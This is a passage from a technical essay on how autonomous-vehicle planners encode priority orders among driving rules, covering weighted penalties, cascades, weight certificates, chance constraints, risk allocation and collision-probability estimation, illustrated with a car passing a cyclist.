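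Bins also permit small priority reversals by design. Choosing B over A means accepting 4 cm of shortfall to save ten seconds. Halder and colleagues call this an *order inversion* and measured the effect on a simple one-dimensional system with eight ranked requirements. Over 10,000 random scenarios, the results came closer to the exact lexicographic solution as they added bins. But finer bins also bring back the strict order's sensitivity to tiny differences, which was a reason for introducing bins. When the priorities are moral, setting a bin's width means deciding how much harm is too little to matter, and that decision needs as much justification as the choice of a weight.

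### Who decides the order

Censi and colleagues ranked human safety first and considered every other ranking between groups of rules open for discussion. They argued that national or global regulations, written after an informed public debate, should set the priorities concerning safety and liability, rather than leaving them to engineers. Manufacturers could then set the remaining priorities.

Regulators have not yet provided such an order. Germany's Road Traffic Act specifies only that human life comes first. *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that traffic rules are often ambiguous and leave drivers to deal with conflicts between them. The exact structure of the hierarchy remains unknown, and researchers have proposed orders that contradict each other. Halder and colleagues rank progress above staying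 in lane, while Xiao and colleagues rank lane keeping above minimum speed. The European expert group's Recommendation 4 does not allow a car to break traffic rules for efficiency, so it would support the order used by Xiao and colleagues wherever leaving the lane is illegal. There, it would also keep their simulated car behind the parked vehicle.

A strict priority order is easier to debate than a list of weights, because a citizen can understand "cyclists' room comes before passengers' time" without knowing the units of either. But people may agree with that rule and still reject what it implies, such as making passengers wait a minute to give a cyclist one more millimetre.

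Studies of human judgment offer only indirect evidence on whether people rank rules strictly. In a virtual driving study cited by Geisslinger and colleagues, Faulhaber and colleagues (2019) concluded that utilitarianism largely describes human decisions in moral dilemmas. This counts against strict rankings between individuals, but it is compatible with putting all human life above property. *Learning to Drive Ethically* points out that preferences in the Moral Machine, an online experiment on crash dilemmas, varied across cultures. This variation makes a single global order harder to justify below the top tier.

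A weighted sum fitted most participants' answers in Geisslinger's survey, which seems to favour trade-offs, but it could also have fitted the answers of someone who always put total risk first. Over a short list of choices, a large enough weight can produce the same ranking as a strict order. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to offer ever smaller gains in safety against ever larger losses of time and see whether people eventually choose to save time. Everyday driving suggests that most would, because drivers who bend traffic rules accept a little more danger to save a few seconds, although they may want a car to behave differently near their own children.

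## When weights can reproduce a strict order

A cascade keeps a strict priority order by solving one optimization per tier, then one more for ordinary performance. A planner with three tiers solves four problems in every cycle, and it may have only a tenth of a second for all of them. Arnström and Garofalo's solver handled six levels in ten milliseconds, but it requires constraints that are linear in the planner's unknowns. Steering and obstacles make most driving problems nonlinear, and cascades are much slower on those. Halder and colleagues ran one with twelve ranked rules on 1,750 CommonRoad scenarios. The cascade found no plan in 51.3% of them, because their version searched by random sampling and had to discard every sample that missed a value fixed by an earlier tier. In the rest, it took an average of 4.9 seconds.

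A weighted sum needs only one optimization, so if some set of weights produced the same trajectory as the cascade, engineers could reproduce the strict order in a fraction of the computing time. Whether such weights exist depends on the shape of the penalties, the traffic situation and how finely the planner measures violations.

### Why no formula captures the whole order

A formula that gave every trajectory one number, lower whenever the trajectory ranks higher, would be ideal, but none exists in general for continuous quantities. In *Lexicographic Descent*, Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024) point out that no real-valued function, not even a discontinuous one, can represent the lexicographic order over pairs of real numbers.

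The standard proof goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu, and the cyclist scene can illustrate it. For any shortfall from 1.5 m, the formula must give a trajectory without delay a lower number than one with a minute's delay, leaving a gap between them. Gaps for different shortfalls cannot overlap, because every trajectory with the smaller shortfall must come first. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so every possible shortfall would have its own fraction. But a shortfall in metres can be any real number between 0 and 1, and there are more of these than there are fractions, so the formula cannot exist.

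However, a planner doesn't need the whole order, because it only has to find the best trajectory. Suppose the lowest delay cost is 4 units if the car leaves the cyclist the full 1.5 m, and falls steadily to 0 at a shortfall of 1 m. With a weight of 10 per metre of shortfall, the best trajectory with full room has a total cost of 4, and the best one with half a metre of shortfall costs 5 + 2 = 7, so the planner correctly leaves full room. The weighted sum still ranks some pairs of trajectories wrongly. If a car leaves full room but drives so slowly that its delay cost reaches 9, its trajectory ranks below the one with half a metre of shortfall. This error doesn't change the planner's choice as long as the quicker trajectory with full room is available.

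### Linear and squared penalties

Engineers usually penalize a violation in proportion to its size or in proportion to its square. Let s be the shortfall in metres. With a weight of 10 and a saving of 4 units of delay cost per metre, the total cost changes by

Linear: 10s − 4s = 6s, which is lowest at s = 0

Squared: 10s² − 4s, which is lowest at s = 0.2

The linear penalty gives the cyclist the full 1.5 m, and the squared one gives 1.3 m. If heavier traffic raises the saving to 12 units per metre, the results change to

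Linear: 10s − 12s = −2s, which is lowest at s = 1

Squared: 10s² − 12s, which is lowest at s = 0.6

The linear penalty jumps from one extreme to the other, as it did between weights of 3.9 and 4.1. A squared penalty starts out flat, and the first few centimetres cost almost nothing. The planner increases the shortfall until the penalty rises as fast as the delay cost falls, which happens at

s = saving per metre / (2 × weight)

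Raising the weight from 10 to 1,000 cuts the shortfall from 20 cm to 2 mm, but no finite weight brings it to zero.

The threshold for the linear penalty comes from the constraint's *multiplier*, the rate at which the rest of the cost would fall if the designer loosened the constraint slightly. In the cyclist scene, the multiplier is the saving per metre. If some trajectory meets the constraint, a linear penalty with a weight above the multiplier leads to the same trajectory as a hard constraint, and engineers call such a penalty an *exact penalty*. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) states that, in general, the weight must exceed the "dual norm" of the multipliers. If the planner adds up several violations and applies one weight to the total, this norm is the largest multiplier.

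Nobody knows the multiplier before solving the problem, and it changes with the traffic. A linear weight of 10 is exact in light traffic, where the multiplier is 4, but has no effect on the choice in heavy traffic, where it is 12. The squared penalty is worse for the cyclist in light traffic but better in heavy traffic, where it leaves 0.9 m instead of 0.5 m. A designer can also add the two penalties together. The sum, 10s + 10s², gives no shortfall in light traffic and only 0.1 m in heavy traffic, where the shortfall grows gradually with the multiplier.

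Linear penalties also remove the reversal between the cyclist and the double line. With squared slack penalties weighted 9 and 1, the car left the cyclist 1.4 m, although it could have left 1.5 m by crossing the line a little further. With linear penalties and the same weights, it leaves the full 1.5 m. Weights of 1.1 and 1 are also enough if other costs are negligible.

### Weight certificates

Hajieghrary and colleagues, most of them engineers at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, extended the exact-penalty condition to a whole priority order. Their planner solves

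minimize J + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w_L V_L

where V₁ to V_L are the total violations of the L tiers, w₁ to w_L are their weights, and J is the ordinary performance cost, such as the deviation from the desired speed.

The sliding line from the swerve-or-brake example becomes a flat surface here, because each trajectory has one coordinate for each tier's violation and one for its performance cost. The weights set the surface's tilt, and they reproduce the cascade if and only if the last trajectory the surface touches as it slides is the cascade's answer. This holds for *convex* problems, in which any weighted average of two permitted plans is also permitted and costs no more than the same weighted average of their costs.

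With linear penalties and linear constraints, the valid weights form a region with flat sides, which a computer can work out:

1. Solve the cascade once.
2. Sort the constraints at its solution into violated, exactly at the limit and comfortably met.
3. Write down the conditions under which this solution also minimizes the weighted sum. They are linear in the weights and multipliers.
4. Choose the weights deepest inside the resulting region, and record their distance from its nearest side as a safety margin.
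5. Solve the weighted problem with these weights and check that the answer matches.

The result is a *weight certificate* for that one planning problem. On 1,000 random test problems, the predicted regions matched direct solutions at every decisive test point.

One of the group's worked examples has two unknowns, z₁ and z₂, each between 0 and 10. The higher rule is z₁ + z₂ ≤ 8, the lower rule is z₁ ≤ 3, and the performance cost is −2z₁ − z₂. The cascade satisfies both rules at z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 5. A weighted sum with linear penalties gives the same answer whenever both weights are above 1, so weights of 2 and 2 work. Weights of 100 and 0.5 rank the rules correctly, by a ratio of 200 to 1, but lead the planner to z₁ = 8 and z₂ = 0. Each unit it shifts from z₂ to z₁ improves performance by 1 and adds a penalty of only 0.5, so it breaks the lower rule by 5 units with no benefit to the higher one.

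Hajieghrary and colleagues proved that no finite weight on a squared penalty reproduces the cascade if a constraint has a nonzero multiplier, that is, if relaxing the constraint would lower the rest of the cost. The squared penalty has zero slope at the limit, so it cannot hold the trajectory there. Close to the cascade's solution, the violation is about the multiplier divided by twice the weight, as in the cyclist scene. In driving simulations, switching from linear to squared penalties significantly increased violations of the lowest comfort rules but had no statistically detectable effect on the safety rules.

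### Spacing the weights by factors of ten

Engineers often space the weights of neighbouring tiers by a factor of ten or more. Hajieghrary and colleagues used default weights of 1,000 for safety, 100 for traffic law and 10 for comfort, but they argue that what matters is whether the weights lie in the valid region, not how far apart they are.

They computed certificates for 14 classes of traffic scene, using recorded drives from nuPlan, a public dataset for testing planners, and obtained valid certificates for 11 classes. In nine of these, the weights deepest inside the region had ratios of 1:1:1 or about 2:1:1. In the other two, the ratios were 168:1:1 and 1,503:1:1.

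The near-equal ratios are weaker evidence than they appear. In three of the nine classes, each weight is 50 million, the middle of the range the group allowed (1 to 100 million). The region in those classes was so large that the allowed range determined the weights, and many widely spaced weights would also have worked.

The stronger evidence concerns the size of the weights. In two classes of scene, the comfort weight had to be at least about 89, but the default was 10. Below that minimum, the planner trades a smoother ride for a speed closer to the desired one, even though comfort ranks higher. Multiplying all three default weights by nine would fix this without changing their ratio. The ratio 100:10:1 only sets the tiers' weights relative to one another, and no such ratio can guarantee that the lowest tier outweighs the performance cost, as a strict order also requires.

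### How long a valid weight lasts

A planner faces a new optimization problem every time it replans, so certified weights are useful only if they stay valid for a while. The group sampled 84 moments from the 14 classes, 2.5 seconds apart. No class had a single set of weights that worked at all of its sampled moments. Weights certified at one moment were valid at another in 85 of 219 comparisons.

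They repeated the analysis every tenth of a second for one episode in which the car follows a slow vehicle. Only nine of 82 certificates were still valid at the next step, and the longest lasted 0.3 seconds. This is probably because the set of constraints exactly at their limits changed in 140 of 143 transitions between steps. Each of these constraints has its own multiplier, so the minimum weights change when the set does.

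Checking exactly whether old weights are still valid requires solving the cascade, which is the computation the weights are meant to save. Hajieghrary and colleagues therefore built a monitor that needs little computation. It checks whether the new plan satisfies the same tiers as at calibration, and runs the cascade if it does not. Over 148 pairs of moments, the monitor detected 55% of the cases in which the weights had expired, and it correctly raised no alarm in 83% of those in which they were still valid. It detected all 16 expiries in one class of lane changes but none of the 16 behind a slow vehicle, the kind of scene in which certificates expired almost at once.

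The monitored planner called the cascade on 35% of steps, above the 20% ceiling the group had set in advance. Its median computing time was 6.10 seconds per step, compared with 1.14 for the weighted sum alone and 10.85 for the cascade. All three were unoptimized prototypes and far too slow for a car.

Invalid weights can have serious effects. In a simulated scene with a slow vehicle ahead, the default weights produced 9.52 m²·s of overlap between the car's outline and another vehicle's (overlap area multiplied by duration), while the cascade produced 0.074 m²·s. Across the 11 classes with certificates, however, the certified weights did not keep the priorities significantly better than the default weights. They did better in five classes, worse in four and the same in two.

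The monitored planner beat the full cascade in nine of 11 scenarios and lost in one. The group treats this result as exploratory because it was one of three such comparisons. One plausible explanation is that the cascade picks the best plan at each step without accounting for where that leaves the car later. Weights that reproduce the cascade perfectly would also reproduce this limitation.

### W-SQP and its squared penalties

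In July 2026, a month before the certificate work, largely the same team presented a faster planner called W-SQP in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026). The paper sorts nine families of driving rules into four tiers: safety, traffic regulation, comfort and efficiency. The planner adds up squared slacks with weights of 100 million, 100,000, 100 and 1. Only the limits on acceleration, steering and speed are hard constraints, so the planner can violate even collision avoidance if it incurs a penalty.

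The team knew that linear penalties would be exact above a threshold weight, but they chose squared penalties because a smooth cost made the numerical solver much more reliable. They describe the result as a bias towards the right priorities, without a guarantee of a strict order.

With squared penalties, widely spaced weights keep most of the violation off the higher-priority constraint, because the planner divides it between conflicting constraints in inverse proportion to their weights. In the scene with the double line, weights of 1,000 and 1 would take only 1 mm of the cyclist's clearance instead of 10 cm. Linear penalties don't need this spacing, which helps explain why near-equal weights can be valid in the certificate study while W-SQP separates its tiers by factors of 100 or 1,000.

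The team tested W-SQP in simulation on 150 scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. W-SQP plans three seconds ahead and replans ten times a second. The median computing time was 28 ms, but the slowest plan took 5.74 seconds. When the team stopped the solver after 90 ms of processor time, the maximum fell to 104 ms. This limit cut short 11.9% of the computations, and in those cases the car used the solver's best attempt. An unfinished attempt can contain positions that the car could not physically reach, off by as much as 15.5 m, so W-SQP runs the first command through its vehicle model before carrying it out.

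Averaged over 16 safety and traffic rules, W-SQP scored only 0.04 percentage points below the recorded human drivers. (Two further rules measure similarity to the recorded path and do not enter this average.) The results for individual rules vary more. These are the percentages of time steps without a violation:

| Rule | Recorded driver | W-SQP |
|---|---|---|
| Keep off non-traversable surfaces | 99.98 | 97.12 |
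| Stay on the drivable surface | 100.00 | 97.94 |
| Keep to the speed limit | 99.50 | 97.25 |
| Keep out of bike lanes | 99.04 | 98.08 |
| Keep a safe following distance | 85.93 | 88.53 |
| Keep clear of objects at the side | 54.99 | 56.85 |

W-SQP puts staying on the road in its highest tier and following distance in its lowest, but in the average a gain on following distance makes up for driving off the road, which a strict order would not allow. The comparison does not show that the planner itself made this trade, because the baseline is a human driver rather than a cascade. The losses on the first three rules in the table averaged 4.8 points in the half of the scenarios where the car strayed furthest from the recorded path and were zero in the other half.

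They may be partly due to the use of a single slack for all the constraints in a tier at each time step, which keeps the problem small. The slack has to cover only the largest violation, so smaller violations in the same tier add no penalty. The constraints also use different units. If the car comes within 2.9 m of another road user instead of the required 3 m, the squared distances give a violation of 0.59 m². With the slack at 0.59, the car may also exceed its road-edge limit by up to 0.59 m without further penalty. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge the mixed units and suggest dividing each violation by its own threshold.

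Further tests indicate that the spacing between tiers matters. With all four weights set to 10,000, the average loss on the 16 rules grew from 0.04 to 0.91 points, and with all four at 100 million it was 1.03 points. Making every penalty stiffer therefore did not replace the ordering. On a subset of 40 scenarios, raising the ratio between neighbouring tiers from 1 to 1,000 while keeping the overall stiffness constant reduced the loss from 1.08 to 0.68 points, so the ratio accounts for a real but modest part of the result.

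### Packing the order into one integer

Widely spaced weights do reproduce a strict order exactly if violations come in whole steps with a known maximum. Suppose there are three rules, and the planner rounds each violation to a level from 0 to 3. Call the levels a, b and c, from the most important rule to the least. The score

16a + 4b + c

keeps the lexicographic order. The two lower rules can add at most 4 × 3 + 3 = 15, which is less than the 16 points for one level of the highest rule. Likewise, c can add at most 3, which is less than one level of b. A trajectory with levels (0, 3, 3) scores 15 and beats one with levels (1, 0, 0), which scores 16.

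Halder and colleagues use this method but give each rule its own number of levels. Each rule gets a block of binary digits within one integer, with the most important rule at the front. In their broken-down vehicle example, collision takes one digit, lack of progress three and lane keeping two. The trajectory that overtakes and returns to its lane has levels 0, 1 and 1 and scores 5. The one that stays in its lane scores 20, and the one that hits the vehicle scores 48. An engineer can add levels to one rule without retuning the others, because the blocks shift automatically.

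Debreu's argument no longer applies because each rule has only finitely many levels. The bins still allow small priority reversals, and finer levels reduce these but make the integer longer. The experiments with twelve rules used two levels for each of the top two rules and 32 for each of the others, which takes 52 binary digits. Standard floating-point arithmetic represents whole numbers exactly only up to 53 binary digits, so one more rule with 32 levels would require special software to keep rounding from erasing the lowest priorities.

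The score is also hard to optimize because it stays constant while a violation changes within a level and jumps at the level's edge, so a solver can't use its slope to find better solutions. Halder and colleagues instead draw random sequences of steering and acceleration commands, shift the search towards those with the best scores, and repeat this 20 times, narrowing the variation each time. The number of samples falls from 1,000 in the first round to 100 in the last.

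This took 0.38 seconds on average, about a thirteenth of the cascade's time, and the plans were as good or nearly as good wherever the cascade found one. The cascade's failures are weak evidence about cascades that use other solvers. Random sampling is also not guaranteed to find the best score, and in about a quarter of the scenarios an existing sampling planner called Frenetix found a strictly better score. The integer ranks the candidates correctly, but the car can still drive a trajectory that breaks a high-priority rule because the search missed a better one.

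### Rewards for keeping a rule

Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, reduce each rule to a pass or a fail. With N rules there are 2^N possible combinations, and the hierarchy ranks them all. A trajectory that keeps only the top rule ranks above one that keeps every rule except the top one. The planner maximizes a reward that rises with this rank:

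R = Σ [a^(N−i+1) · step(ρᵢ) + ρᵢ / N]

Here i is a rule's rank, with 1 the most important. The margin ρᵢ is positive if the trajectory keeps rule i and negative if it breaks it, and step(ρᵢ) is correspondingly 1 or 0. The constant a must be greater than 2, and every margin must lie between −a/2 and a/2.

With three rules and a = 2.01, passing them earns 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01 points, in order of priority. Passing the top rule therefore earns 2.07 points more than passing the other two together. The second part of the formula, the average margin, can differ by at most 2.01 between two trajectories, so it only decides between trajectories that pass and fail the same rules.

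This tie-break can reverse the priorities when no trajectory can satisfy the top rule. Suppose two trajectories both leave the cyclist too little room, with margins of −0.2 and −0.8, and both satisfy a lower-priority rule on delay, with margins of 0.1 and 0.9. Their averages are −0.05 and 0.05. The planner selects the second trajectory because its earlier arrival gives it the higher average, even though it passes much closer to the cyclist. Adding separate rules for smaller gaps would fix this, but it would bring back the levels that Halder and colleagues use.

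Veer and colleagues replace the step with a steep S-shaped curve so that a gradient-based solver can be used, and the ranking then holds only approximately. With their settings for two rules, a trajectory that keeps the top rule by a margin of 0.01 gets about 57% of that rule's 4.04 points, and one that breaks it by the same margin gets about 43%. The difference is about 0.6 points, much less than the 2.01 points for the second rule, so near the limit the planner can break the higher rule slightly to keep the lower one.

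The curve also has many local maxima, where a solver that moves in small steps can get stuck. Veer and colleagues first search coarsely over 7,776 trajectories, built from combinations of accelerating, braking and steering, and then improve the best one in ten small steps. Planning took about a tenth of a second and never more than 0.133 seconds, even with seven rules.

They tested the planner in six simulated scenes with the same settings. When a stationary car blocked the lane, the planner's car stopped if it was going slowly enough. Otherwise, it changed lanes if there was a gap and used the shoulder if there was none. This is the intended order, although the planner knew in advance how the other vehicles would move.

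### Weights that change during the search

Penlington and colleagues keep the violations continuous and let the weights change while the solver is working. Their method, *lexicographic descent*, minimizes

g₀(k) · r₀ + g₁(k) · r₁ + g₂(k) · r₂ + …

where r₀ is the violation of the most important rule, r₁ that of the next, and k counts the rounds of the search. In each round, the solver takes a few steps with fixed weights, and then the weights change. Each weight has to become negligible compared with the one above it as k grows, as with the sequence 1, 1/k, 1/k².

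For any two trajectories with different violations, the sum ranks them correctly from some round k onwards, but that round depends on the pair. Suppose the sum gives weight 1 to the shortfall in the cyclist's room, in metres, and weight 1/k to the delay, in seconds. If one trajectory leaves the cyclist 1 mm more room but takes a minute longer, the sum ranks it higher only once k exceeds 60,000. If it leaves only a tenth of a millimetre more, k must exceed 600,000. Smaller differences require a larger k, so no finite k is large enough for every pair.

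Starting with mild weights has an advantage over both a cascade and a very large fixed weight. Suppose the top tier measures only the distance from an obstacle, and a gradual solver settles on a path to the right of the obstacle, where the road soon ends. When the solver turns to the later tiers, it can adjust that path but may never find the one on the left. If progress counts during the first rounds, the solver can move to the left-hand path before the top tier dominates. Penlington and colleagues found that their method reached the lexicographic optimum in a toy problem and outperformed a cascade in a driving case study.

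The proof shows only that the search approaches the *stationary points* of the top rule, where no small permitted change reduces its violation at first order. Such a point need not be the best one available, and the proof guarantees nothing about the lower rules, so it covers much less than a full strict order. A cascade with the same kind of solver has the same limitation. The weights on the lower rules must also shrink slowly enough to keep influencing the search, and Penlington and colleagues derive a necessary condition for this.

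The method needs smooth rules, so it typically squares the violations. A car has to act after a limited number of rounds, when the weights are still finite. If the top rule conflicts with the rest of the cost, the squared penalty then leaves a small violation, as when the car leaves the cyclist 1.3 m instead of 1.5 m.

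## Limits on the probability of harm

A planner that gives the cyclist's clearance strict priority plans a gap of exactly 1.5 m whenever a wider one would take longer. But its sensors measure the cyclist's position with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. If errors in either direction are equally likely, half of these passes leave the cyclist less than 1.5 m. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, point out that optimized plans typically push against their constraints and leave no margin for error. Adding a margin reduces the risk but can rarely eliminate it, because an error larger than the margin is usually still possible. Their planner therefore limits the probability of violating a constraint.

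### From a probability to a margin

A *chance constraint* has the form

P(the trajectory violates the condition) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest probability the designer accepts. In the cyclist scene, the actual gap is the planned gap d plus an error with standard deviation σ. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the constraint becomes

d ≥ 1.5 + z · σ

Here z is the number of standard deviations that an error in the dangerous direction exceeds with probability ε. With σ = 0.3 m, the planned gaps are:

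| Limit on leaving less than 1.5 m | z | Planned gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.50 m |
| 5% | 1.64 | 1.99 m |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.20 m |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 2.43 m |

The planner can treat the result as an ordinary hard constraint with a larger margin. Lowering the allowed probability of harm from 5% to 0.1% adds only 44 cm to the margin, because large errors are very rare under a bell curve. The margin is too small if large errors are more common in practice than the curve predicts. Some planners use wider margins that keep the probability within the limit for any error distribution with the same spread.

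The event whose probability is limited matters as much as the percentage. If the designer limits the probability of touching the cyclist to 0.1% but does not limit the probability of leaving less than 1.5 m, the planned gap shrinks to 0.93 m.

Separate limits can also express a priority. In an example by Ono and colleagues, a small personal aircraft flies from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts by way of a scenic area. The plan allows a 1% chance of missing these goals but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a no-fly zone or a storm. No gain in sightseeing can justify exceeding the second limit. A large penalty for entering a storm would not guarantee this, because the accepted probability would still depend on the benefit of taking the risk.

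A chance constraint does not penalize risk below its limit. With a limit of 5%, the car will plan a gap of 1.99 m instead of 2.43 m to save a tenth of a second, even though this makes it fifty times as likely to pass the cyclist too closely. That plan meets a tolerable-risk standard but does not give the cyclist strict priority. A designer can add a cost that rises with the probability of passing too closely, which restores an exchange rate between risk and time, but only for risks below the limit.

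### Per step, per manoeuvre and per trip

A percentage means little until the designer says what it covers. A three-second plan in steps of a tenth of a second has 30 steps. Suppose the probability of violating the condition is 1% at each step. If the errors at different steps are independent, the probability of at least one violation is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

The same limit per step can allow a probability of harm anywhere from 1% to 30% for the whole manoeuvre. By *Boole's inequality*, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the total cannot exceed 30%. It can be as low as 1% if the sensors misplace the cyclist by the same amount throughout the pass.

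*Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) gives the exact probability that a trajectory is safe as a product with one factor per step. Each factor is the probability that the step is safe, given that all the earlier ones were. These conditional probabilities are hard to compute, so many planners use Boole's inequality to divide an overall limit ξ into shares γ₁ to γ_N, as *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) does:

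P(violation at step k) ≤ γ_k for every k, with γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_N ≤ ξ

Dividing a 5% limit equally over 30 steps allows 0.17% per step, which raises the planned gap from 1.99 m to 2.38 m. If the car is beside the cyclist for only five steps, most of the allowed risk goes unused. *Risk allocation* gives larger shares to the riskier steps. With nearly 1% for each of the five close steps and almost nothing for the rest, a gap of about 2.20 m is enough.

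Ono and colleagues optimize the shares to find a better plan within the same overall limit. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) takes unused risk from points on the path that stay well below their share and gives it to points that exceed theirs. Even a good allocation is usually too cautious because Boole's inequality neglects correlations between errors, as *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) notes. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) avoids part of this excess caution when planning over a tree of possible futures. Two branches cannot both come true, so their probabilities at any one moment add up exactly, and only the sum over time is cautious. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* warns that overestimating risk can leave a robot with no feasible plan,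 so that it freezes.

Dividing a risk budget is a moral matter when the risks fall on different people. If a cyclist and a pedestrian share one 5% budget, the planner may allocate 4.9% to whichever of them takes more time to protect. Separate limits for each person prevent this but do not limit the total, since ten people at 1% each can add up to a 10% chance of hitting somebody. A designer who cares about both fairness and the total needs a limit for each person and a limit on the total.

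Even a limit on the risk of a whole plan does not limit the risk of a whole trip, because every new plan starts with a new risk budget. Risk also accumulates across manoeuvres. If a car passes 200 cyclists a year with a 0.1% chance each time of leaving too little room, it has an 18% chance of doing so at least once that year. A sequence of choices can therefore exceed a limit that each choice meets, which is one source of the moral paradoxes about thresholds. Zheng and colleagues' general formulation limits the probability of violating a safety condition at any time in an unlimited future. No car with a constant, independent risk at each step could meet that limit, however small the risk.

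### Estimating the probability of a collision

The gap to a cyclist is a single number, but a collision between two vehicles depends on their shapes, positions and headings. The most general way to estimate its probability is *Monte Carlo sampling*. It draws many possible positions and headings for the other vehicle and counts how often the two vehicles overlap. The estimate varies between batches of samples. If the true probability is 0.1%, about 37% of batches of 1,000 samples will contain no collision, and the planner will record a risk of zero.

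Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning*, found that fluctuations in sampled estimates of collision probability became manageable only above about 10,000 samples. Drawing that many samples took about 23 times as long as their own method. The fluctuations also disturb the solver, because an unlucky draw can make a plan close to the limit infeasible when it was feasible in the previous round.

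Their method covers each vehicle with overlapping circles and calculates the probability that circles from the two vehicles touch. The circles extend beyond the vehicles, so the method never underestimates the risk, but its overestimate can be large compared with a strict limit. When two vehicles passed each other in opposite lanes, the estimate with two circles per vehicle was up to about ten percentage points higher than with three. Using more than three circles made little difference.

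Tolksdorf and colleagues built this estimate into a model predictive controller with a fixed limit on collision probability at every step. In simulated overtaking, the controller produced the same trajectory each time it solved the same problem, always found a feasible plan, and drove more cautiously as uncertainty grew. But Tolksdorf and colleagues have no proof that a feasible plan will always exist at the next step.

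*MoCCA* (Kern and Birkner, 2026) uses one circle per vehicle and moves it to where the two vehicles are closest. This is fast and less cautious, but the circle no longer covers the whole vehicle, and the estimated collision probability can be too low. Kern and Birkner derive an upper limit on the error, which depends mainly on the distance between the vehicles and the uncertainty about their orientation. The Munich planner can also underestimate collision probability. Geisslinger notes that its bell curves extend past the edge of the road, so they assign some probability to places where the other vehicle cannot be and too little to the road itself.

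Combining the probabilities along a path introduces further errors. Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi (2023), in *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path*, simulated a round robot that passes a round obstacle whose position is fixed but uncertain. They compared several estimates over three paths and ten levels of uncertainty:

- Treating every moment as independent pushes the estimate towards 100% as the time steps get finer, even for a safe path.
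- Adding up the probabilities, as Boole's inequality allows, has a similar problem. With many points along the path, the sum predicted a certain collision even in the safest cases. With only 25, it was too low for the most dangerous path because it missed collisions between the points. With 50, its largest error was 28 percentage points.
- Dividing the space into small independent cells gave errors of up to 78 percentage points.

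The group's own method adds up the probability density of the obstacle's position along the path and multiplies the result by the width of the strip the robot sweeps. Its overall error was 11% smaller than that of the sum with 50 points. However, when the group used it to plan paths with at most a 20% chance of collision, it always underestimated the risk and accepted some paths that exceeded the limit. The sum overestimated the risk in all but one case and would have rejected some acceptable paths. If the limit protects people, overestimating the risk is preferable to underestimating it, even when the error is larger.

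The tests also showed that more uncertainty about an obstacle's position can lower the calculated probability of a collision, because the probability spreads over a wide area and little of it falls on any one path. At high uncertainty, Paiola and colleagues' planner stopped going around the obstacles and took a straight path. A car with poor sensors could therefore meet a limit on collision probability more easily than a car with good ones. The limit on the probability of leaving less than 1.5 m avoids this problem, at least for limits below 50%, because the required margin always grows with σ.

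### Limits that count severity

A limit on collision probability treats a scrape at walking pace like an impact at 50 km/h. To count severity, let X be the harm from a trajectory, on a scale from 0 to 1. The simplest remedy is to limit the expected harm, the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability:

E[X] = p₁H₁ + p₂H₂ + … ≤ R_max

Expected harm still treats a likely small injury and an unlikely grave one as equal if the products are the same. Two other measures, both from finance, look at the bad outcomes separately. *Value-at-risk*, or VaR, is the smallest level that the harm does not exceed with probability α. *Conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR, is the average harm in the worst 1 − α of cases:

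CVaR_α(X) = minimum over t of { t + E[max(X − t, 0)] / (1 − α) }

A solver can treat t as one more unknown, which makes CVaR practical to optimize.

Suppose trajectory A has a 1% chance of a collision with harm 0.2, and trajectory B has a 0.2% chance of a collision with harm 1.0. With α = 99.5%, the measures are:

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a collision | 1% | 0.2% |
| Expected harm | 0.002 | 0.002 |
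| VaR | 0.2 | 0 |
| CVaR | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Worst case | 0.2 | 1.0 |

A 0.5% limit on the probability of collision forbids A and allows B, although B can cause the most severe harm. VaR at the 99.5% level also favours B, because B's severe collision is so rare that it falls entirely within the worst 0.5% of cases, which VaR ignores. CVaR at the same level favours A because it averages harm over those cases. This result depends on the level α. If CVaR averages over the worst 1% of cases or more, A and B tie, as they do on expected harm. As α approaches 100%, CVaR approaches the worst-case harm, regardless of how probable that harm is.

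In the cyclist scene, a designer could require an average gap of 1.5 m over the worst 5% of passes. The planned gap would then be 2.12 m, compared with 1.99 m under the 5% chance constraint, because the average also depends on how far the worst passes fall short.

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) applies these measures to rulebooks by giving each rule a risk measure and an acceptable threshold. In its worked example, the ranking of trajectories depends on the measure chosen for the top rule. One choice is equivalent to a chance constraint of 0.1% on collisions. No trajectory is best under every choice, so the priority order alone does not determine what the car does. To make severity easier to estimate, *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) extends the method of covering vehicles with circles from the probability of a collision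 to its expected severity.

If a controller minimizes the sum of expected costs with no separate limit on harm, inconvenience can outweigh danger. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020), Goodall discusses a Google patent in which a car waits behind a truck that blocks its view of a traffic light. The car could move into the left lane to see better. The patent assigns a cost of 20,000 to being hit by an oncoming vehicle and a probability of 0.01%, which gives an expected cost of 2. Interfering with a planned right turn costs 50, so it counts 25 times as much as the crash risk. A separate limit on expected harm would stop the car from accepting a much larger crash risk to avoid missing its turn.

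### The Munich planner's maximum acceptable risk

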